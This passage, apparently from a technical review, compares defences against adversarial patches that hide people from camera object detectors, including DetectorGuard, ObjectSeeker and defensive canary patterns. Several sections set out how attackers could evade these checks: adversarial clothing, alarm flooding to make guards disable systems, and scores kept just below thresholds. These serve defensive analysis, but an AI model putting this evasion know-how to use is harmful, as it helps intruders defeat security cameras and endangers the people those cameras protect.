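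The size of each step could help the attacker. The algorithm runs the detector only after a gain of 5%. If this means 5% of the image's area, each step adds about 18 of the 361 blocks. A 48×48-pixel patch touches at most 16 blocks in a 416×416-pixel image, so a search that starts on the patch could include the whole patch, at full strength, the first time the detector runs.

A defender could respond by choosing the regions without looking at the picture, for example by always testing the same overlapping rectangles, so that no patch could influence the choice. Some defences with a mathematical guarantee use masks fixed in advance for a similar reason. But this takes more runs of the detector, because wherever a person stands, at least one region must show enough of them and leave out the patch.

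Any tolerance the defender adds gives the attacker a range of scores to aim for. For example, if the check counts a person as lost only when their score falls below 0.4, the attacker can aim for 0.45 in the whole image, which hides the person at a detection threshold of 0.5 without raising an alarm. Keeping the score in that narrow range would be difficult with a printed patch in front of a real camera, because changes in light and distance constantly shift the score.

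### Clothing that leaves little of the body clean

Adversarial clothing weakens the first step of the argument, because it may leave no clean region large enough to show a recognisable person. A camouflage T-shirt and trousers, like those in the 2023 design, leave only the wearer's head, neck, forearms, hands and feet free of the pattern.

The 2022 texture adds another problem because any piece of the cloth is meant to work as an attack by itself. A cardboard patch may have little effect while only a corner of it is inside the region, so the detector has a chance to find the person before the rest comes in. Even a small piece of the texture may be enough to suppress the detection.

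In the 2022 test, the texture hid the wearer about three times as often on a dress as on a skirt, which suggests that coverage matters a lot. A skirt leaves the whole upper body free of the texture, so the check would probably catch most of the cases where a skirt hides the wearer from the detector. A dress also covers the upper body, so it is more likely to get past the check.

The check flagged all 20 images of the adversarial T-shirt by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, but the shirt's pattern didn't cover the wearer's head or legs, so this is little evidence of how the check would handle a full outfit. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues doesn't test other defences against such outfits, because they leave attacks printed on surfaces such as clothes and cars to future work.

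Retraining the detector may work better against adversarial clothing, because it doesn't depend on parts of the body being free of the pattern. *PBCAT* (Li, 2025) reports that this kind of training improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over previous defences against one recent adversarial texture. A system could also use the retrained detector in the consistency check, and the check would still catch anyone the detector recognises in part of the image but misses in the whole.

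The simplest way to evade the check is to walk past the camera under a large cardboard box, which needs no optimisation. The detector then recognises nothing in any region, so there is no lost detection for the check to catch. The box would also fool any other defence that relies on recognising the person, but a guard watching the screen would notice it at once. Adversarial clothing is a more serious threat because a camouflage outfit could look fairly ordinary to the guard.

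### Small and distant people

A detector may recognise people far from the camera only when it sees the whole figure. Someone 170 cm tall who appears 340 pixels tall in the image has a head about 46 pixels high, which is larger than one of YOLOv2's 32-pixel cells. At four times the distance, the whole figure is 85 pixels tall and the head about 12. A detector might still recognise the figure, but probably not the head alone. The check would then find nobody in the clean regions, and a patch that hid the person would raise no alarm.

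Most patches also weaken with distance, which partly offsets this problem. The danger is greatest with patterns that still work far away, such as the foil pattern for thermal cameras, which hid most wearers at 8 metres.

Enlarging each region before running the detector, so that a distant head covers more pixels, would cause false alarms because the check would then compare detections made at different scales. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 pixels tall in an image 416 pixels wide. If the software crops a region 104 pixels wide and enlarges it to fill the detector's input, the pedestrian becomes 80 pixels tall. The detector finds them in the crop but misses them in the whole image, where they are too small, so the check raises a false alarm. This would happen in every frame while the pedestrian was in view.

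To avoid such false alarms, the software has to process the region and the whole image at the same scale. Blanking out everything outside the region keeps the scale the same but misses small people. Enlarging the whole image by the same factor as the crop would also work, but in this example the detector would have to process 16 times as many pixels.

### When a clean image breaks the rule

The rule assumes that a detector never loses a correct detection when it is shown more of the picture. It also assumes, less safely, that every detection in a small region is correct. A detector may mistake a coat on a hook for a person when the region shows little else, then recognise it as a coat once the rest of the rack is in view. The check treats this correction as a person disappearing.

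Such mistakes should be more common in small regions than in whole images, because YOLO uses the surrounding scene to avoid mistaking background for objects. A check that blanks out most of the image removes some of that context, then restores it as the visible region grows. Mannequins, statues, posters and reflections are likely causes of these false alarms. A 2021 test on 100 clean images produced none, which suggests that they are not very common in ordinary photographs, but a camera facing a clothes shop would be a much harder case.

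Crowds can cause false alarms through duplicate removal. Suppose two people stand with their centres 30 pixels apart. While the region shows only their heads, their boxes are 40 pixels wide and overlap by 10. If the boxes are equally high, their intersection over union (IoU) is 10 / 70, or 0.14, and the detector keeps both. When their bodies come into view, the boxes are 100 pixels wide and overlap by 70, so the IoU is 70 / 130, or 0.54. Duplicate removal with a limit of 0.5 then deletes one box, the number of people detected falls from two to one, and the check raises an alarm.

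Comparing positions instead of counting people would prevent this false alarm, because the remaining box covers both heads. But an intruder with a patch could then hide by walking close beside an accomplice without one, whose box would cover the intruder's head. Counting would catch this attack, so the defender has to choose between more false alarms in crowds and vulnerability to this attack.

### Provoking alarms on purpose

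An attacker can also set off the consistency check repeatedly. A guard who gets an alarm every few minutes will soon ignore the alarms or switch the system off, and the attacker can then walk in with any patch that fools the detector.

An attacker could cause alarms by sticking a hiding patch on a wall or pillar in the camera's view. Earlier experiments on image files showed that patches can suppress objects they don't touch. The detector would then find each hidden passer-by in some regions of the image but not in the whole image. The check would be right that a patch was present, but its alarms would point to innocent people. A guard who recognised the cause could remove the patch. Giving away T-shirts with an adversarial print would be harder to counter, because the wearers would keep moving and might not know what the pattern does.

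An attacker who knows nothing about the detector could try the same thing with an ordinary picture. For example, a face printed on the side of a van might be detected as a person in a small region but as part of the van in the whole image. Whether a picture works would depend on the detector, but the attacker only needs to see whether guards respond.

Defenders could ignore repeated alarms from the same place, which would prevent repeated false alarms from stickers, posters and coats on hooks. But an intruder who noticed this could hide a person there. It is safer to show the guard the region where the detector found a person, next to the whole image. The guard could dismiss a coat in a second or two, but someone would still have to check every alarm.

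## Which other defences look for disagreement, and can any give a guarantee?

Two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, guarantee mathematically that no single patch within stated limits can hide certain objects. Like the consistency check, both look for disagreement between two analyses of the same image. The guarantee covers far fewer objects when the patch is on the object itself, where most hiding patches are placed. Other defences compare a detection with the rest of the scene, with the object's movement, or with a test pattern that the defender adds to the image. These give no guarantee, although the test patterns did better than both DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker in a comparison run by the test patterns' own developers.

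### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that, for one object in one labelled photograph, the defence will find at least part of the object or, in some designs, raise an alarm under every attack in a stated set. That set might be all single square patches that cover 1% of the pixels, at any position in the image. The proof assumes nothing about the pattern on the patch, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and the defence.

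Researchers calculate certificates on test photographs because the calculation needs the object's true position and the patch's size. A camera system has neither, so a guard can't know whether the person on the screen is a certified case. Researchers therefore report certified recall, the share of labelled objects in a test set that have a certificate. An object without a certificate may still be hard to hide, because the proof may be too weak to rule out an attack.

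The argument for the consistency check is not a certificate, partly because the patch can influence how regions grow. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker check the same set of regions in every image, so the patch cannot change which regions they examine.

### DetectorGuard: objectness that no box explains

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, combined an ordinary detector with a second network that can see only small pieces of the image. The defence has five steps:

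1. Run the ordinary detector and keep its boxes.
2. Run the second network, BagNet-33, which produces a grid of local features. Each feature depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels. An image 416 pixels square gives a grid of 48 by 48.
3. Slide a window of 8 by 8 cells over the grid and score every object class in each window. Add up the scores at each place, and mark the places where the highest object score passes a threshold. The marks form the objectness map.
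4. Erase the marks inside each of the detector's boxes, since the box explains them.
5. If the remaining marks form a large cluster, raise an alarm. Otherwise, output the detector's boxes unchanged.

The small receptive field limits how many cells a patch can affect. A patch 32 pixels wide affects at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 cells along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 cells in the grid. In a network with receptive fields as large as those of ResNet-50, the same patch could affect every cell.

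A few cells could still outweigh the rest by taking extreme values, so DetectorGuard replaces every negative value with zero before adding. For example, if each of a window's 64 cells adds 1 to the score for "dog" and a patch controls 20 of them, the patch can't push the total below 44. Adding any amount of evidence for "background" wouldn't help the patch either, because the map ignores the background score.

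Like the consistency check, the comparison works in one direction only. It raises an alarm when there are marks without a box, but not when there is a box without marks. BagNet recognises objects much less reliably than a modern detector, so its mistakes would set off constant alarms if both kinds of mismatch counted.

The software certifies an object if the detector finds it in the clean photograph and the marks inside its true box still form a cluster for every allowed position of the patch. To check the second condition, the software takes each position in turn, sets all the cells that the patch could reach to zero, and looks for a cluster in what remains inside the box. An attacker who removes a certified object's box therefore leaves a cluster that no box explains, which raises the alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm only by leaving a box that covers part of the object.

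However, that box can have any label. A box labelled "teddy bear" accounts for the marks as well as one labelled "person", so an alarm system that reacts only to people could still miss an intruder. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking the label with a second classifier that resists patches.

With YOLOv4 as the detector, the defence lowered AP on clean images only slightly, from 92.9% to 92.4% on PASCAL VOC and from 73.6% to 73.4% on COCO. It raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images, and even the lower rate would be too high for a camera that runs all day. With a second GPU, the two networks can run in parallel with almost no added delay. On a single GPU, the defence takes about twice as long as the detector alone.

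The guarantee covers few objects. Against a patch 32 pixels square, Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of VOC objects when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on top. On COCO the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. When they simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, the VOC figures rose only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so BagNet limits the result much more than the detector does.

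This is partly because about 15% of the objects in VOC and 44% of those in COCO are smaller than the patch, which can cover them completely. Large objects are certified more often. For example, about 60% of the dogs in VOC had certificates against a nearby patch.

### ObjectSeeker: cover half the picture, many times

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, dropped the second network and ran the ordinary detector on many partly covered copies of the image:

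1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones.
2. For each line, make one copy with everything on one side covered and another with everything on the other side covered. This gives 120 copies.
3. Run the detector on all the copies and on the original image.
4. Discard a box from a covered copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
5. Group the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, and replace each group with one box that encloses them all. Output these along with the boxes from the original.

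Wherever a single patch lies, some of the lines miss it, and covering the side of such a line that contains the patch removes it completely. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's shape, size or position. On a clean image, the boxes from the covered copies mostly duplicate the original boxes, so step 4 deletes them. When a patch hides someone, the original image has no box for that person, so the boxes from the covered copies survive.

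This is the principle of the consistency check with fixed regions. If the detector finds an object in part of the image but misses it in the whole image, the object is included in the output instead of triggering an alarm.

But the regions are cruder than those of region growing. Suppose a person's box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high in an image 416 pixels square, and a patch covering 1% of the image, about 42 pixels wide, starts 80 pixels below the top of the head. With lines 14 pixels apart, one copy shows at least 164 pixels of waist and legs and another at least 66 pixels of head and shoulders, but no copy shows both without the patch. A growing region could include the head, both arms and the legs while leaving out the chest.

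An attacker who knows step 4 could make the detector report a decoy box in the original image, so that it deletes the good box from the covered copy. The certificate takes this into account. For every allowed patch position, at least one copy without the patch must contain a box that satisfies

(0.6 × A − B) / C > T

Here A is the area of the box, B is the area of the part outside the object's true box, and C is the area of the true box. T is the share of the object that the defence has to find. For the legs in the example, A is 100 × 164 = 16,400 pixels, B is 0 and C is 30,000, so the left side is 0.33. A decoy can delete this box only by covering more than 60% of it, which means covering at least about a third of the person. The output therefore always includes a "person" box on at least that much of the person, either from the covered copy or from the attacker.

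In the main tests, T is 0, so finding any part of the object counts, however small. Xiang and colleagues compared both defences on YOLOR, a later detector in the YOLO style, using a square patch that covers 1% of the image. "Close" means that the patch doesn't touch the object's box but is at most about a tenth of the image away from it. The figures are certified recall in per cent.

| Photographs | Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any label | ObjectSeeker, correct label |
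|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | far | 32.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| VOC | close | 25.1 | 49.8 | 46.7 |
| VOC | on the object | 12.0 | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| COCO | far | 13.7 | 44.6 | 41.5 |
| COCO | close | 8.0 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| COCO | on the object | 3.0 | 18.1 | 15.5 |

ObjectSeeker covers far more objects than DetectorGuard and can also guarantee the label. With that guarantee, it lowered AP on clean images by 1.4 points on VOC (from 94.3% to 92.9%) and by 1.0 point on COCO.

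For someone carrying a patch, the relevant rows are those with the patch on the object. On VOC, the detector's threshold was set so that it found 80% of the objects without an attack, and 18% of all objects had a certificate. More than three-quarters of the objects it could find therefore had no guarantee. On KITTI, a set of driving photographs, certified recall was 82.3% with the patch far from the object and 10.3% with the patch on it.

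The figures also look better because they use T = 0, which requires detecting only a sliver of the object. Averaged over every value of T from 0 to 1, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches on the object. A sliver may be enough to alert a guard, but a robot steering around an obstacle needs to know where the rest of it is.

The guarantee still holds if the output is a "person" box around the entire image, because that box covers all of the person, but a box that large may not be useful. Xiang and colleagues also built a version that guarantees an intersection over union above 0.5, which rules out such boxes. It certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against patches far from the object.

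These certified figures are a lower limit on protection. The proof assumes the attacker can choose any pixel values and the worst position for each object, while a printed patch loses colour and detail and is rarely in exactly the worst place. When Feng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on photographs of printed patches, it scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

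In the same tests, 28.2% of clean images were wrongly flagged. ObjectSeeker has no alarm of its own, so Feng and colleagues presumably counted an image as flagged when the covered copies added a box. An extra box lowers AP only slightly, which would explain how the defence can do well on AP yet flag so many clean images. If that reading is right, the result also matters for the consistency check. It would mean that detectors often find something in part of a clean image that they don't find in the whole image, at least when they run on 120 parts.

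Running the detector 121 times is slow. Feng and colleagues measured 1.4 to 5.0 seconds per image on one GPU. Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 40 milliseconds by using ten lines in each direction instead of 30, halving the width of the images and spreading the work over eight GPUs. Certified recall for far patches barely changed, at 58.4% on VOC. However, DetectorGuard certified more objects when computation was limited to less than about 20 times that of the plain detector.

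### Several patches, large patches and false certificates

Ma and colleagues, who made DisPatch, criticise ObjectSeeker for handling only one patch per image. ObjectSeeker covers everything on one side of a line, so if a person has one patch on their hat and another on their shoes, covering both can leave little more than an arm in view.

When two people each wear a patch, a copy that covers one person's patch may still show the other's. That second patch is some distance away and will often do no harm, but the proof no longer applies.

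ObjectSeeker can handle two patches by applying two masks to each copy of the image. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 200 VOC images, with two patches that each covered 0.5% of the pixels. Certified recall was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they were on it. The test used 40 masks, which gives 1,600 pairs. The full set of 120 masks would give 14,400 pairs, and a single image would take roughly three to ten minutes at the speeds Feng and colleagues measured.

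DetectorGuard needs no extra masks for several patches, because its map just loses more cells. Xiang and Mittal tested this with the simulated perfect detector on 50 VOC images. Adding a second 32-pixel patch lowered certified recall from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches on the object and from 22.4% to 18.0% for close patches, but recall stayed at 27.3% for far patches. They checked only a sixteenth of the possible pairs of positions, so the figures for two patches are estimates and could be too high.

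When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, ObjectSeeker's certified recall dropped steadily for patches on the object but barely changed for patches far from or close to it. Adversarial clothing is the extreme case of a large patch on the object, because it may leave no clean part of the wearer large enough to certify.

An attacker who exceeds the stated limits may even get a wrong answer certified. *DorPatch* (2024) demonstrated this on image classifiers protected by PatchCleanser, a certified defence that classifies many masked copies of an image and checks whether the labels match. The attack scatters pieces of the adversarial patch over the image and optimises them to keep working when a mask covers some of them. The masked copies then all receive the same wrong label, which PatchCleanser certifies.

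PatchCleanser's proof is sound, but it assumes that one mask can cover the patch. There is no way to tell from the image whether an attacker has broken this assumption. ObjectSeeker's certificates can only be computed for photographs whose objects are already known, so an attacker can't get a false one from a live camera, as they could with PatchCleanser. A scattered pattern could still hide a person in every masked copy of the image, and the output would look the same as for an empty scene.

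### Does the object fit the scene, or move as it should?

Some defences compare an object with its surroundings. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) trains one autoencoder per object class on how that class usually relates to the rest of a scene. If a detector labels something a boat but the picture shows a street, the boat autoencoder reconstructs the context badly, which makes the label suspect. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) uses a language model instead. Written descriptions of pictures record which objects appear together, so the model can be used to check whether a list of detected objects is plausible, whichever detector produced it.

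This method suits attacks that change a label better than attacks that hide an object, because a street with one pedestrian missing still looks ordinary. A two-stage detector may still propose a region for the hidden person and label it "background", which a check can examine, but the list of final detections contains no trace of the person. The method also has little context to use when an intruder is alone in a bare corridor.

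An attacker can get past a context check by making the false label fit the scene. *ADC* (2022) optimises the image both to fool the detector and to pass the context check, and it got past such checks in most of its tests. The attack changed pixels throughout the image, which is easier than fooling both with a printed patch. With a patch, the attacker could choose a target label that already suits the place, such as "dog" in a park.

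PercepGuard (2023) checks an object's label against its movement. It follows the object's box from frame to frame and feeds the sequence of positions and sizes to a recurrent neural network, which predicts the object's class from that track alone. A disagreement with the detector's label suggests an attack. For example, if a patch makes the detector label a car as a pedestrian, the box is still wide and still moves at the speed of a car.

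Feng and colleagues compared PercepGuard with their own defence on 147 tracks from driving videos, in which attacks made YOLOv3 label cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781, and their defence scored between 0.812 and 0.834. The comparison is small and the tracks were difficult to build, so the gap of three to five points is weak evidence that either defence is better.

When a patch hides its wearer from the detector, PercepGuard has no box to follow and so nothing to compare. But real patches rarely work in every frame, so the wearer's track would keep breaking off and starting again. A different test from PercepGuard's could treat a track that ends in the middle of the picture as suspicious, although people also disappear behind pillars and parked vans.

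### Defensive patches

The defence by Feng and colleagues uses software to add its own pattern to the image after the camera has taken it, so nothing changes in the scene. There are two kinds of pattern, which they call the canary and the woodpecker.

The canary is a small picture of an object that a security camera rarely sees, such as a zebra. Feng and colleagues optimise its pixels so that the detector finds the zebra in a clean image but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the zebra, the software raises an alarm. The woodpecker starts as random noise, which they optimise to cancel the patch's effect. If a person appears after the software adds the woodpecker, something was probably hiding that person.

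Both patterns have to go near the hidden person. The software looks for the low-scoring boxes that a hidden person still produces, keeping those that score at least 0.05 for YOLO models or 0.075 for Faster R-CNN. It merges overlapping boxes and puts the pattern at the centre of the resulting box or 30 pixels to the left, right, above or below. If it finds no such box, it treats the image as clean and stops.

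The training objectives differ mainly in one sign:

canary loss = 2 × L_clean − L_attacked

woodpecker loss = L_clean + L_attacked

For the canary, L_clean and L_attacked measure how badly the detector finds the zebra in clean and attacked images. Because of the minus sign, training favours a canary that disappears near a patch, and the factor of 2 stops it from becoming so fragile that it also disappears in clean images. For the woodpecker, the same terms measure how badly the detector finds the real people. Training needs only 16 to 120 attacked images, depending on the detector, and does not change the detector.

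Feng and colleagues tested the patterns on 8,760 attacked images, including 1,960 photographs of printed patches, and on 6,071 clean images. They used four kinds of attack and five detectors, but trained each detector's patterns on only one kind of attack. The table gives F1 scores and the share of clean images that each defence flagged. UDF, one of the rival defences, puts a trained frame around the image.

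| Defence | F1, attack known to the defender | F1, other attacks | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.953 | 0.926 | 4.9% |
| Woodpecker | 0.895 | 0.873 | 1.4% |
| Canary, then woodpecker | 0.961 | 0.947 | 5.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.814 | 0.716 | 28.2% |
| UDF | 0.689 | 0.769 | 5.3% |
| LGS | 0.610 | 0.617 | 5.8% |
| DetectorGuard | 0.278 | 0.527 | 15.5% |
| SAC | 0.828 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

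The combined defence's overall score of 0.964 corresponds to catching about 97% of the attacked images. It did best on printed patches, with F1 scores of at least 0.995, but those photographs came from only 14 situations. SAC failed on patches unlike those in its training, as it did in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. DetectorGuard's weak result fits its low certified recall, since it can flag a hidden object only if it detects that object itself.

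Some of the false alarm figures may be unreliable. DetectorGuard's overall rate of 15.5% is lower than the rates for both groups of clean images it was calculated from (17.5% and 37.3%), which the small overlap between the groups can't explain. DetectorGuard's developers measured only 1% to 4%. A higher detection threshold leaves fewer boxes to match the objects on the map, which can raise the false alarm rate, so different settings could cause much of the gap between their results and the 15.5%.

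The combined defence's false alarm rate of 5.5% is also too high for continuous use, at least where people are always in view. Empty scenes should cause far fewer alarms, because they contain few weak boxes and the software stops when it finds none. The woodpecker alone flagged only 1.4% of clean images, but it missed more attacks. Some of its false alarms may be caused by real people who scored just below the threshold, and these would bother a guard less than alarms caused by a coat.

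The patterns are fast, with the combined defence taking 50 to 143 milliseconds per image, or about ten frames a second at typical speeds. The consistency check took 1.52 seconds on older hardware. Feng and colleagues did not include the check among the defences they compared, so there is no direct evidence of which catches more patches.

Ma and colleagues object that both defensive patches and DetectorGuard only raise an alarm and don't help the detector make a correct prediction. This is fair for the canary, but when the woodpecker works, it recovers a box for the hidden person, which a system could pass on to a guard or a car.

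The defence also works on objects other than people, though its results vary more. In tests on YOLOv8, the combined F1 score was 0.965 for cars, 0.920 for bicycles, 0.870 for trains and 0.830 for dogs.

Feng and colleagues choose the picture and its position at random for each image, to resist attackers who know the defence. With five pictures and five positions, an attacker's patch would have to work with all 25 combinations. They tested defence-aware attacks on 688 images and report that the attacks could not completely bypass even a limited form of this randomisation. The scores in the table come from a fixed zebra picture in a fixed position, so they measure the defence without randomisation.

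Randomness makes the attack harder, but patch makers already optimise over random changes of angle, size and light, and 25 more variations are not many. An attacker could also avoid the patterns altogether. If a patch pushes the score of every box around the wearer below 0.05, the software finds nowhere to put a canary and passes the image as clean, so the random choice makes no difference. This is harder than pushing the scores below the usual detection threshold, especially with a printed patch, and someone would have to measure how often it is possible.
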